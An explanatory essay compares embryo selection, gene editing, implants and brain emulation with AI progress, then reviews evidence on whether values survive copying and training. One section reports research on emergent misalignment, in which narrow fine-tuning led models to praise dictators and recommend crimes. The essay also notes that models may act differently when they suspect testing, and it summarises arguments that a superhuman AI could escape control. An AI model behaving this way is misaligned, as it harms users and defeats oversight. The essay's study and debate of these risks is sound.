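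The second figure is not a forecast, because researchers fitted the scores to people alive today, and the scores would probably become less accurate as the population moved outside that range. There may also be hidden drawbacks. The Infinitesimal describes an analysis of British data in which variants associated with higher intelligence in the children who carried them tended to be associated with lower intelligence in children whose parents carried them. Some unknown bias probably explains this result, but the result is still a good reason to distrust predictions that cover several generations.

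Laboratory techniques might shorten the three centuries. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight said that making eggs from other cells was a priority because each IVF cycle produces so few embryos. More embryos alone would add little, as the table shows. If scientists could also turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, they could combine these with eggs and sperm made from other couples' embryos and select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. In theory, five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 36 points. Nobody has done this with human embryos, and the first children would bear the risks of an untested procedure.

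### Editing embryos

The most important recent experiment on gene editing came from Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University, which released its results on 1 June 2026. The older CRISPR/Cas9 method cuts both strands of the DNA, which sometimes causes embryos to lose large pieces of a chromosome. Egli's team used base editing, which changes a single letter without cutting both strands. Moran reports in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* that this avoided the damage. The team edited two places in the genome of single-cell embryos and started no pregnancies. Egli says the technique is not ready for reproductive use.

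Two edits are enough to correct some inherited diseases, but they would do almost nothing for intelligence. Suppose that 1,000 variants, all with equal effects and each present in half of all copies of the genome, account for 20% of the variance in IQ. The effect of one favourable copy, *a*, then follows from

1,000 × ½ × *a*² = 0.20 × 15², so *a* = 0.3 points.

Matching the 7.3 points from selection would take about 24 correct edits in the same embryo, or about 77 if the effect were spread over 10,000 variants. Scientists would also have to know which DNA letters to change. But a polygenic score mostly identifies stretches of DNA that tend to accompany higher ability, and the letter that causes the difference may lie nearby. If each edit had a 1% chance of doing serious harm, an embryo with 24 edits would have a 21% chance of being harmed, and one with 100 edits a 63% chance.

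In the long run, though, editing has far more potential than selection, because it isn't limited to the variants two parents carry. In the same example, 100 successful edits would add 30 points. SynBioBeta quotes Anomaly as saying that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

Kornienko describes heritable editing as banned worldwide. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison for creating the first gene-edited babies, whom he announced in 2018. The United States ban is only a clause in Congress's yearly spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. It doesn't stop privately funded laboratories from editing embryos they never implant. Alexis Komor, who helped develop base editing, told Scientific American that the Columbia team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among researchers,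 and she called the work a gateway to enhancement, as Tangermann reports.

Some companies want to go further. Nucleus supported the Columbia research, and its chief clinical officer was a co-author. D'Agostino reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has backed Preventive, a start-up that studies embryo editing. *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑* (王, 2026) reports that Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, worries the research could inspire wealthy people to try base editing on embryos. A rich couple could break the rules and use the technique long before it was safe, but they would have one child with a few altered genes, who would not be an adult until the late 2040s.

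### Whether a second species could form

Kornienko's arithmetic suggests that gene editing is far from creating a new human species. Any two people differ at about 3 million of the roughly 3 billion letters in the human genome. Neanderthals differed from us about three times as much, so Kornienko generously sets the threshold for a new species at twice the ordinary difference, or 6 million letters. Enhanced people would therefore need to differ from everyone else by about 3 million letters beyond the ordinary 3 million. Even 10,000 edits, far more than anyone can make today, would supply only a third of 1% of those extra differences. The edits would also have to be mostly the same in all enhanced people, even though their parents would want different things.

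Kornienko accepts that counting DNA letters is a crude test, because reproductive isolation matters more. Two groups become separate species when something stops them from having children together for long enough. When only distance separates them, this usually takes hundreds of thousands of years, and Kornienko guesses that gene editing might shorten it to a thousand. Human populations on different continents lived apart for many thousands of years and remained one species.

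Isolation can also happen quickly. A few finches that reached a new Galápagos island bred with the locals, and their offspring had such large beaks that local birds wouldn't mate with them. Within two generations, the offspring were breeding only with each other. Enhanced people might also find everyone else unattractive, but Kornienko doubts that all of them would. A few mixed marriages in each generation would keep genes flowing between the groups.

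Someone could also deliberately prevent enhanced people from having children with most of humanity, in principle, by editing the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other or by rearranging whole chromosomes. These changes would give the child no benefit, and Kornienko thinks only a totalitarian state would impose them. Reproductive isolation could perhaps also arise as a side effect. If companies delivered dozens of improvements on an extra, artificial chromosome, mixed couples might not pass it on reliably, so parents who had paid for it would have a reason to want their children to marry people who also had it.

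A second species is therefore very unlikely to emerge for centuries. But as Kornienko concedes, people can treat others as a separate kind without any biological basis, and they could still resent families who had bought an advantage, despite the 36% overlap in test scores.

### Implants

Brain-computer interfaces are the only route to enhancement that could change an adult within months. So far they have mostly restored abilities that patients had lost. To enhance a healthy person, an implant would have to do something better than the person already can by speaking, typing or looking.

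Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, says today's implanted chips usually record from up to 1,000 neurons at a time, about one in every 86 million in a human brain. The newest research probes reach several thousand. Adding electrodes means pushing more threads into the brain, and each thread damages tissue. Microscopes can follow about a million neurons at once in mice, but only after the neurons have been genetically altered to glow when active and surgeons have exposed the brain.

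An implant could instead connect its owner to an AI system. The AI would then do most of the thinking, and somebody who asked the same system by phone would get nearly the same help a few seconds later. The important division would be between people with access to the best AI and people without it, and that division has already begun.

### Copying a human brain

Emulation could produce the largest gap. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well. But if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either remember it or say the memory was missing.

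Building one requires recordings of what the neurons do, a map of how they connect, and a model that combines the two. Mapping has progressed the most, though only in small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | all |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | all |
| Mouse | about 70 million | a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain |

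The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the roundworm to about $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. At that rate, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

A complete map is also not enough to emulate a brain. Scientists have had the roundworm's wiring for nearly forty years and still can't emulate the worm faithfully. The best recordings capture only about half of its neurons, and fewer when the worm is free to move. In 2024 a team at Berkeley used the fruit fly's map to build a model that responded to simulated sugar much as a real fly does when feeding. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was switched off at the time, and that the model couldn't fly, learn or court a mate.

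In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had gone further and used an emulated fly brain to control a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Other researchers objected strongly. Eon had joined existing models of the fly's brain and body, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, acknowledged that his team couldn't trace the neurons that drive the muscles because nobody had scanned the body. In response, Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed standards of success. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, so two years seems far too short a time to emulate one.

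In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran the largest brain simulation by number of neurons, with 86 billion, about as many as a human brain has. It used 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI, and covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, so the simulation did not copy any particular person's brain. They also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections.

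*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) argues that the hardest thing still to learn is how connections between neurons change over hours and days. Most existing models keep every connection fixed. A human brain copied that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn or form new memories. The changes are difficult to measure because the methods that show single connections clearly enough destroy the tissue, so nobody can look at the same connection twice. An emulation that got the rules for these changes slightly wrong might resemble the original person after years on a strong drug, with a recognisable character but different moods and habits of learning. Zanichelli and colleagues add that researchers don't know which other details an emulation needs, such as hormones or the brain's non-neuronal cells.

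The first human emulations would also be expensive to run. The same essay estimates that one emulation at normal human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million by the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips each, that is enough for 2,000 emulations. If the chips needed rose in proportion to speed, one of Hanson's typical ems, running at 1,000 times human speed, would need half the world's supply. Hardware will improve, but emulations that arrived soon would be very expensive and too few to amount to a new population.

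Most experts expect human brain emulation to take decades. Schons once thought the idea absurd, partly because a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Schons now thinks new ways of enlarging tissue, colouring neurons and tracing them with AI could cut this to about five years and $100 million, and that a human emulation is likely within "the next few decades". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. For the mouse brain, MIT's McGovern Institute reports longer estimates of another 10 to 15 years, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* says modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

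Even enthusiasts are unsure that emulation will ever work for people who have already died. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving bodies and brains for future revival. On average, they gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. The sample is tiny and its members have unusual faith in the idea. The answer also depends on how well today's methods preserve a brain.

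### Compared with the pace of AI

AI is improving much faster than any of this. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*.

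METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Embryo selection has no comparable feedback, because children selected this year can't help improve the method until they grow up.

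Points on Epoch's index are not IQ points, so a gain of 14 a year can't be meaningfully compared with a gain of 7 a generation. Comparing how long each kind of improvement takes is fairer. During a nine-month pregnancy, the best AI score would rise by about 10 points at the earlier pace, twice the margin by which Fable 5.2 beat the previous record. A child from an embryo selected in December 2026 will turn 18 in 2045. By then AI developers will have had time to build dozens of new models, while the child will still have only the few extra IQ points from selection.

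Faster AI would also speed up the other routes, but by very different amounts. It could find better genetic scores and safer ways to edit embryos within a few years, but the children would still take about twenty years to grow up. Emulation has no such delay. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, well before anyone emulates a human. AGI could then trace neurons and design experiments. Preparing and scanning a brain would still take time, as would trials on mice, so the essay estimates that emulation would follow about a year later at the earliest, with six months as a very optimistic limit. If that is right, AI at least as capable as ems would already exist when the first ems arrived.

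The first large gap will almost certainly be between humans and AI, and in some kinds of work it has already opened. A gap between people with good access to AI and people without it will probably come next. Genetic selection will add a few IQ points to the children of people who can afford it, and will begin to affect adult society in the 2040s. People with heavily edited genomes and human emulations are likely to come later still, unless AI brings emulation forward.

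A long halt to AI development is the most plausible way for enhanced children to grow up before AI far surpasses them. If governments stopped AI development for fifty years but left fertility clinics alone, two generations of selected and perhaps edited children could grow up in that time, and the oldest fears about enhancement would become much more relevant. Without such a halt, the children whom Annas and colleagues feared would grow up in a world where AI was already far more capable than they were.

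## What evidence there is that values survive copying, training and selection

Nobody has emulated a human mind, so all the evidence about whether values would survive emulation is indirect. Long studies of ordinary people show how much values change while the brain stays intact, and a perfect copy would be at best that stable. Injury and disease show how character can change when part of the brain does, as it might in a flawed or edited copy. History shows how much whole societies can change while brains hardly change at all. Language models learn from human writing without having a human brain, so they show how much culture alone can pass on. There is almost no evidence about competition among copied minds, which is the process behind Bostrom's fears.

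### How far people's values move

Most psychologists who study values use Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes benevolence, tradition, security, power and hedonism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Researchers ask people how important each value is to them as a guiding aim, so the answers are better evidence of people's norms and ambitions than of whether they can feel jealousy or enjoy singing.

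Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 from 2008 to 2020. They compared how each person ranked nine values in 2008 with how the same person ranked them in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. Baby-boomers averaged 0.64 and Millennials 0.48. The researchers also checked, for each value, whether the people who cared most about it in 2008 were still the ones who cared most about it in 2020. The average correlation for this comparison was 0.44.

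That looks like a lot of change, but much of it is probably noise in the answers. Even one year apart, the correlation was only 0.53, and few people acquire new values in a year. If real change over one year is negligible, dividing one figure by the other roughly removes the noise:

0.44 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 0.83.

Values seem fairly stable over twelve years, but small changes can add up. If every further twelve years had the same effect, the correlation with the original values would fall to about 0.15 after 120 years.

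Change slows with age, so this projection is probably too gloomy. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) followed 270 people from their twenties and found that their values correlated at 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels, one of 1,209 peace activists over 18 years and one of 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. Values kept changing until about the age of 40. Concern for others and for order and tradition grew, while interest in power and success declined. An emulation of someone scanned at 25 might therefore have noticeably different values from an emulation of the same person scanned at 45.

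Nobody knows how a mind changes in its second century. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 26 years, the length of the longer German panel, in about nine and a half days.

The values people care about most tend to change least. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. The average correlation between the two surveys was 0.55 for values and 0.75 for personality traits. But among people who gave a value high importance, the correlation for values was about 0.77. For the wish to have wealth and resources, it was 0.92 near the top of the importance scale and 0.25 near the bottom.

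Kindness is an exception. The correlation for caring about others was about 0.50 at both ends, so people who prized it highly were no steadier in it than anyone else. Lake and colleagues suggest that social pressure makes people act kindly whether or not kindness matters much to them. If so, some of our kindness depends on what other people expect of us, and a perfect copy of a kind person could lose that support in a society with different expectations.

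Most of these correlations measure whether people keep their places relative to one another. If everybody lost interest in friendship at the same rate, those who cared most about it would still care most, and the correlation would stay at 1. Changes in the average matter more to the question of whether human values survive.

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies of how people's values shifted after events such as war, migration, education and the birth of a child, or simply over time. The average shift was about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. War and terrorism had the largest effect, shifting the importance of security, conformity and tradition by 0.94 standard deviations, though that figure is based on only three samples. The results varied so much that Pop and David doubt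 that a single average is meaningful. Values shifted by 0.28 to 0.46 standard deviations with the passage of time, at least as much as the shifts linked to education, so some life events may add little to the effect of ordinary ageing.

### What a damaged brain changes

A blow to the head can change someone's character permanently. *Personality change after traumatic brain injury* (Burns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 studies and estimated that about 29% of patients develop a personality disorder. Under a looser definition of personality change, the estimate was 68%, or 43% after adjusting for small studies that probably went unpublished. The changes generally lasted in the follow-up studies, though many of those studies were small. Researchers most often described irritability, depression and mood swings, and only three studies listed a loss of empathy. Injury seems to disturb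 people's control over their feelings more often than it removes the feelings.

Dementia gives a clearer view of the separate parts of character, because different forms of it damage different brain circuits. *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies, covering 236,360 patients, of behaviour that harms others or breaks the law, from traffic offences and urinating in public to violence. Such behaviour occurred in 53% of patients with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front of the brain. It occurred in 12% of those with Alzheimer's disease, best known for destroying memory, and 6% of those with Parkinson's and similar conditions. The studies defined and recorded the behaviour differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

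In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked 248 people, mostly partners of patients with neurodegenerative disease, whether the patient still seemed to be the same person. Changes in moral traits such as honesty and kindness were by far the best predictor of their answers. Memory loss had no measurable effect once the researchers accounted for other symptoms.

An emulation could therefore remember its childhood perfectly and still have lost its decency, so asking a copy about its past would not test whether its values had survived.

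But these diseases don't show that an employer could remove a worker's conscience and keep the worker's skills. In Strohminger and Nichols's survey, relatives rated the damage to everyday functioning at about 3.9 out of 5 for frontotemporal dementia, slightly higher than for Alzheimer's. This evidence is consistent with Hanson's premise that brains would be hard to edit profitably. Disease is a very crude form of editing, however, and careful experiments on emulations might find edits that do less damage.

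### Whether history has changed human nature

Hanson and Caplan disagree about how much people have changed over history. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson says we should expect our descendants to differ from us as much as we differ from our ancestors. He thinks historical fiction hides how different our ancestors were by making them more modern. Caplan replies on Econlib that he has read a lot of fiction written in earlier eras and sees "a largely constant human nature" in it. He finds Shakespeare's characters more credible than those in modern fiction, and ancient Roman historians easier to understand than modern ones. He thinks research on other cultures supports the same conclusion.

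Old books are a biased sample of past values, because people kept copying and performing the works that still moved them. A Roman play that no one understood after 300 years was much less likely to survive. Nearly all the writers also belonged to a literate minority.

Understanding a character's motives also doesn't require sharing the character's norms. At the start of the *Iliad*, Achilles is furious because his commander has taken a captive woman whom Achilles had been given as a prize. Modern readers recognise his wounded pride, but hardly any think he had a right to own her. Caplan has good evidence about drives and emotions, and Hanson has good evidence about norms, so both can be largely right. Hanson leaves some room for this in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, where he says that old people find the world has changed "even apparently in its deepest values".

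Hanson now also worries about why norms change. He explained his theory of "cultural drift" to the podcaster Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. In 1700, he says, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them close to starvation. They tried to do things as their parents had, and changed too slowly for anyone to notice. If one of them adopted a harmful marriage custom, it shrank and its neighbours absorbed it, so bad customs disappeared without anyone having to understand which ones worked.

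Hanson thinks four changes have broken this process. Governments merged the peasant cultures into one or two hundred nations, and the world's elites have since become so alike that he sees nearly a single culture. Wealth and peace now protect societies from the consequences of bad customs. Economic growth has sped up so much that cultures have to adapt roughly 50 times faster than they did in 1700. Youth movements deliberately change norms for reasons that, in his view, have little to do with whether the society will last.

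Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates, which he traces to about half a dozen cultural trends. He expects a decline like Rome's, after which religious groups with large families would set the world's values. One such group, the Amish, has about 400,000 members and doubles every 20 years. At that rate, they would pass today's world population of 8 billion in about 290 years. Hanson thinks they are good people, but he expects them to care little about open inquiry, which is what he values most in our culture.

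The forecast of collapse is the weakest part of Hanson's argument. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after the interview, Hanson's interviewer doubts that a smaller population would stop innovation, and points out that the economist whose model Hanson uses says his results are not a forecast. A growth rate that has held for a century might not hold for three more. Some deliberate campaigns, such as those for vaccination and clean water, have helped societies survive, so activism isn't as random as Hanson suggests.

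Hanson's claim that values drift doesn't depend on the collapse, though. Within about ten generations, with almost no change in human brains, much of the world gave up inherited rank, arranged marriage and slavery. Copying brains faithfully would therefore do little to preserve norms. By Hanson's account, an economy of emulations would also have even less variety than ours, with copies of about 1,000 people doing most of the work. Selection would be strong again, since these copies would live close to subsistence, but it would favour whichever norms were most profitable.

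### What language models have taken from human writing

Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and then train it further to behave as an assistant. If AI inherits human culture, as Hanson and Moravec argue, these models should already show signs of it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on the same ten scales as those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, which asks the same questions in many countries. The distance between the two most dissimilar countries was 0.484, and most of the models were further than that from even the country they resembled most.

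The models also resembled one another. Of the 21 models the researchers examined closely, 11 gave a narrower range of answers than the people of any single country. Many of the most advanced models came closest to the rarest of five human types, the roughly one in ten people surveyed who prize excitement, power and independence. Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrowness to the companies' later training, which aims to produce stable and controllable tools. If they are right, the models learned a wide range of human values from text, and the companies then chose a small part of that range.

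Surveys can mislead about how closely a model's values match people's. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested models in three languages against people from five countries. The results depended on the sampling method and on whether a model reasoned before it answered, so the same model could seem more or less human. A model could also match people's average answers without matching the relationships between them. For example, people who rate obedience highly also tend to rate tradition highly, and a model might get both averages right but miss that connection.

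Models can reproduce such connections when they play a part. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), researchers told models to answer as people with particular values, and every model's answers formed the same circle that Schwartz found in humans. Language models have evidently learned how human values relate to one another. But a model can play a person with certain values without holding those values itself, and these results cover only role-play, whereas Zhang and colleagues studied how models answer by default.

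The consistency of a model's own values is harder to judge. A model's internal settings don't change between conversations, so researchers usually compare its answers across contexts, rather than across years as they would a person's. *Stick to your role!* adapts the two measures from the Dutch panel by testing each model in five contexts and correlating the results. Zhang and colleagues asked two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the same questions five times. Both were steady on mathematics, but they answered inconsistently on more than half of the questions that asked them to choose an emoji to suit a tweet. Because choosing an emoji involves little moral conviction, this result is better evidence about models' tastes than about their values.

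Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the instructions was enough to shift some of a model's values, while others changed only with further training. Users cannot change these more stable values through instructions, but the company can still change them by retraining the model, so their stability offers only limited reassurance that inherited values will last.

### How little training it takes

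In 2025 researchers found that a small amount of narrow training could change a model's behaviour broadly. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how the model then began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of character who would secretly hand over bad code, and then behaved like that character elsewhere.

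Later experiments in the same 2026 paper support this explanation. In one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, four unrelated kinds of narrow training all drew on one small set of patterns in the model's internal activity that existed before the training began. When the researchers blocked these patterns during training, the rate of bad answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the patterns to a model without such training, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%.

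Narrow training on other subjects makes a model answer unrelated questions badly about as often as training on code does. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models, each narrowly trained on medicine, finance or sport. Each answered 168 unrelated questions eight times, and the share of bad answers was 26.8% for the medicine model, 34.5% for the finance model and 27.3% for the sport model.

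About seven answers in ten were still acceptable, so the training didn't replace one character with another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the change was broad but affected some questions much more than others. The percentages also don't carry over well to other models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and found that models with the same score on a common test could misbehave in different ways. It also warns that a model may give worse answers simply because the training has made it less capable.

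Even so, none of Pop and David's 35 studies found anything like this. People who do shoddy work for a month don't usually start to admire tyrants. The closest human parallel is probably damage to the front of the brain.

The results support the claim that AI inherits human culture, but they make it much less reassuring. Human writing includes swindlers and tyrants as well as decent people, and a model learns to imitate all of them. Whether it behaves well depends on which of these characters its later training brings out, and training on a few thousand more examples can bring out a different one.

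### A simulated society whose members hardly drift

Values might also change through contact with others, without any retraining. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested this with 1,238 simulated people, or personas. Each persona had the background of a real World Values Survey respondent and a position on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from valuing survival and security to valuing self-expression. The personas argued in pairs about subjects such as retirement age and water limits for farmers. After each conversation, the AI model summarized it, and the persona carried the summary into the next conversation. The researchers ran the whole simulation on three models and had another AI system judge which values each persona expressed.

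| Model | Personas that expressed their assigned values at the start | Personas that drifted later | Share with moderate values at the end (19.8% as assigned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 6.6% |

Hardly any personas drifted, but the society's values ended up very different from those the researchers had given it. Personas with moderate views on both scales became much rarer. The share of personas that were both traditional and focused on survival rose from 10.3% to 18.4% with GPT-4o and to 39.2% with Gemma.

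Both results hold because they are measured from different starting points. Atif and colleagues measured drift from a persona's first two conversations, but measured the distortion of the society from the profiles they had assigned. Most of the distortion happened before they began to measure drift. For example, if they had assigned moderate views to 100 personas, and 60 of those talked like strict traditionalists from the first conversation onward, the drift would be zero, but only 40 moderates would be left.

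Some of the initial errors came from the persona descriptions. When the researchers removed details such as age, country and religion from 82 personas and left only the values, the share that GPT-4o portrayed correctly at the start rose to 71%. The details may have prompted the model to play a stereotype. The low drift is also weaker evidence of stable values than it seems, because the average persona had only about six conversations, and nothing in the simulation rewarded some values over others or let successful personas multiply.

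The people who build emulations could make the same mistake. If they compared an emulation with its earlier self every year, they might find no drift, even though its values had differed from the scanned person's since its first day. To detect that difference, they would need to measure the person's values before the scan and compare the emulation's values with those.

The main limit on all these tests of models' values is that a model might answer differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

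### Which human values are most likely to last

Of the three things people may mean by keeping human values, the evidence is best for keeping drives and emotions, but only in minds that copy a human brain. Readers still recognise the anger and pride in very old books, and even serious brain injuries tend to disturb feelings rather than abolish them. A sufficiently accurate emulation would probably still get angry, proud and lonely unless someone edited it. There is no comparable evidence for AI systems, because all these experiments record what models write, which cannot show whether a model feels anything.

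The evidence mostly counts against norms surviving. Human norms have changed enormously while brains stayed the same, they can break down when disease damages particular brain circuits, and training a language model on a few thousand examples can undermine its norms.

Much less is known about the activities that people enjoy for their own sake. Leijen and colleagues found that the importance of pleasure to individual adults hardly changed over twelve years, but a mind could keep its taste for pleasure and lose all interest in music, friendship or children. None of these studies tracked such interests individually. Researchers could do so fairly cheaply in the next long-term panel study, and the results would give anyone who later made an emulation a baseline for comparison.

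## Whether the argument for fearing AI applies equally to changed humans

Our successors might keep most human values and lose a few. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that losing even one crucial value could be as bad as losing them all. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. Metamorals are roughly the standards by which we revise our morals. This thesis, value fragility, has shaped much of the fear of advanced AI. Hanson thinks the arguments for that fear would apply just as much to changed humans, and that this is a reason to doubt those arguments.

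### Losing one value

Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all our values. One lacks only boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another enjoys the same feelings we do but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it can feel that it has made a discovery or found the perfect lover when it hasn't. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible.

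He would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thinks such a galaxy will exist only if someone in it wants it to be interesting. Human boredom, which makes us want novelty for its own sake, is one design that evolution happened to produce. Most minds would explore only while exploring was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. A cleverer mind wouldn't see this as a mistake, because it would be one only by a standard the mind didn't have.

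In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) looks for a more general argument behind these examples. The closest he finds is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start aiming at it. In the extremal version, two measures that agree on ordinary cases diverge when someone pushes one to its extreme. Carlsmith borrows an illustration from Scott Alexander. All the train lines between two stations in the San Francisco area follow the same route, so it doesn't matter which train you take. But if you stay on to the end, the red line takes you to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

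An invented example shows how this could happen with values. Suppose a good future needs enjoyment, discovery and variety, and its worth is the three amounts multiplied together, so a future that lacks any one of them is worth nothing. At first, 20 units of resources are spent on each, and a powerful mind gets 10 more to spend.

| Who decides, and how freely | Enjoyment | Discovery | Variety | Worth to us |
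|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8,000 |
| A mind with our values | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 12,704 |
| A mind that ignores variety, spending only the extra 10 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 12,500 |
| The same mind, free to move everything | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| A mind that gives variety half the weight of the others, free to move everything | 28 | 28 | 14 | 10,976 |

The mind that ignores variety does almost as well by our standards as a mind that shares them, as long as it can spend only the extra 10 units. Anyone watching would conclude that its values were fine, but once it can move everything, it leaves us with nothing.

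The last row supports an objection from Katja Grace, which Carlsmith mentions, that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special ways of being slightly different. His minds lack a value completely, whereas a mind that cares half as much about variety would lose us only 14% of what we could have had. The example therefore doesn't support Yudkowsky's sometime suggestion that nearly any small change would be disastrous. The result also depends on multiplying. If we added the three amounts instead, the mind that ignored variety would give us a total of 70, the same as a mind with our values. Some people think roughly this way, including friends of Carlsmith's who would be content with endless repeated bliss. Carlsmith says that extremal Goodhart is far from an airtight argument, because nobody has said clearly enough when and why the agreement breaks down.

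### Why training might not settle what a mind wants

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that if we build superhuman AI, we will by default lose control of it. One of their main reasons is that training a mind to behave well doesn't determine what it will want later.

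Their favourite comparison is with human evolution. Our ancestors survived better if they ate energy-rich food, so they evolved a taste for sweetness, which led them to ripe fruit. Then people invented sucralose, which is intensely sweet but provides almost none of the energy that the taste evolved to help us find. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares makes the same point with Oreos and Doritos. There was always a small gap between what our ancestors enjoyed and what was good for them, and new technology made it large.

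By analogy, an AI system might serve people in training because it wants something that usually goes along with serving them. If it became powerful enough, it could get that thing more directly. Hanson quotes the book's warning that such a system might invent "its own sucralose version of subservience". Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can foresee what that would be, but they are confident it wouldn't involve a world of happy, free people. They compare such a world to one in which every home contains a large prime number of stones. An alien species could value that, but most wouldn't, and the AI is about as unlikely to share our idea of a good world. It would then kill us while getting what it did want.

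### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that the book's arguments "prove way too much", because the same steps would lead to conclusions hardly anyone accepts. He divides all future creatures that training or selection has changed into a small group, "us", and a much larger one, "them". By the book's reasoning, we can't predict what "they" will want, and they will be far more powerful than us, so they will kill us. We must therefore prevent any large group of changed descendants from ever existing, whether they are machines or our own great-grandchildren. Hanson adds that if changed minds are so unlikely to feel joy, the changed "us" won't feel any either, so it's hard to see why the deaths of that smaller group would matter.

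Hanson (2012) had already used this method on a passage about machines we couldn't bargain with, from Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, replacing the machines with "descendants". He thought the passage worked just as well, and concluded that its real subject was conflict between generations. He called people who would hold back progress until they could fully control future values "value totalitarians", though he allowed that their approach deserved consideration. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him comparing fears about AI with fears about immigrants and about young people who question tradition.

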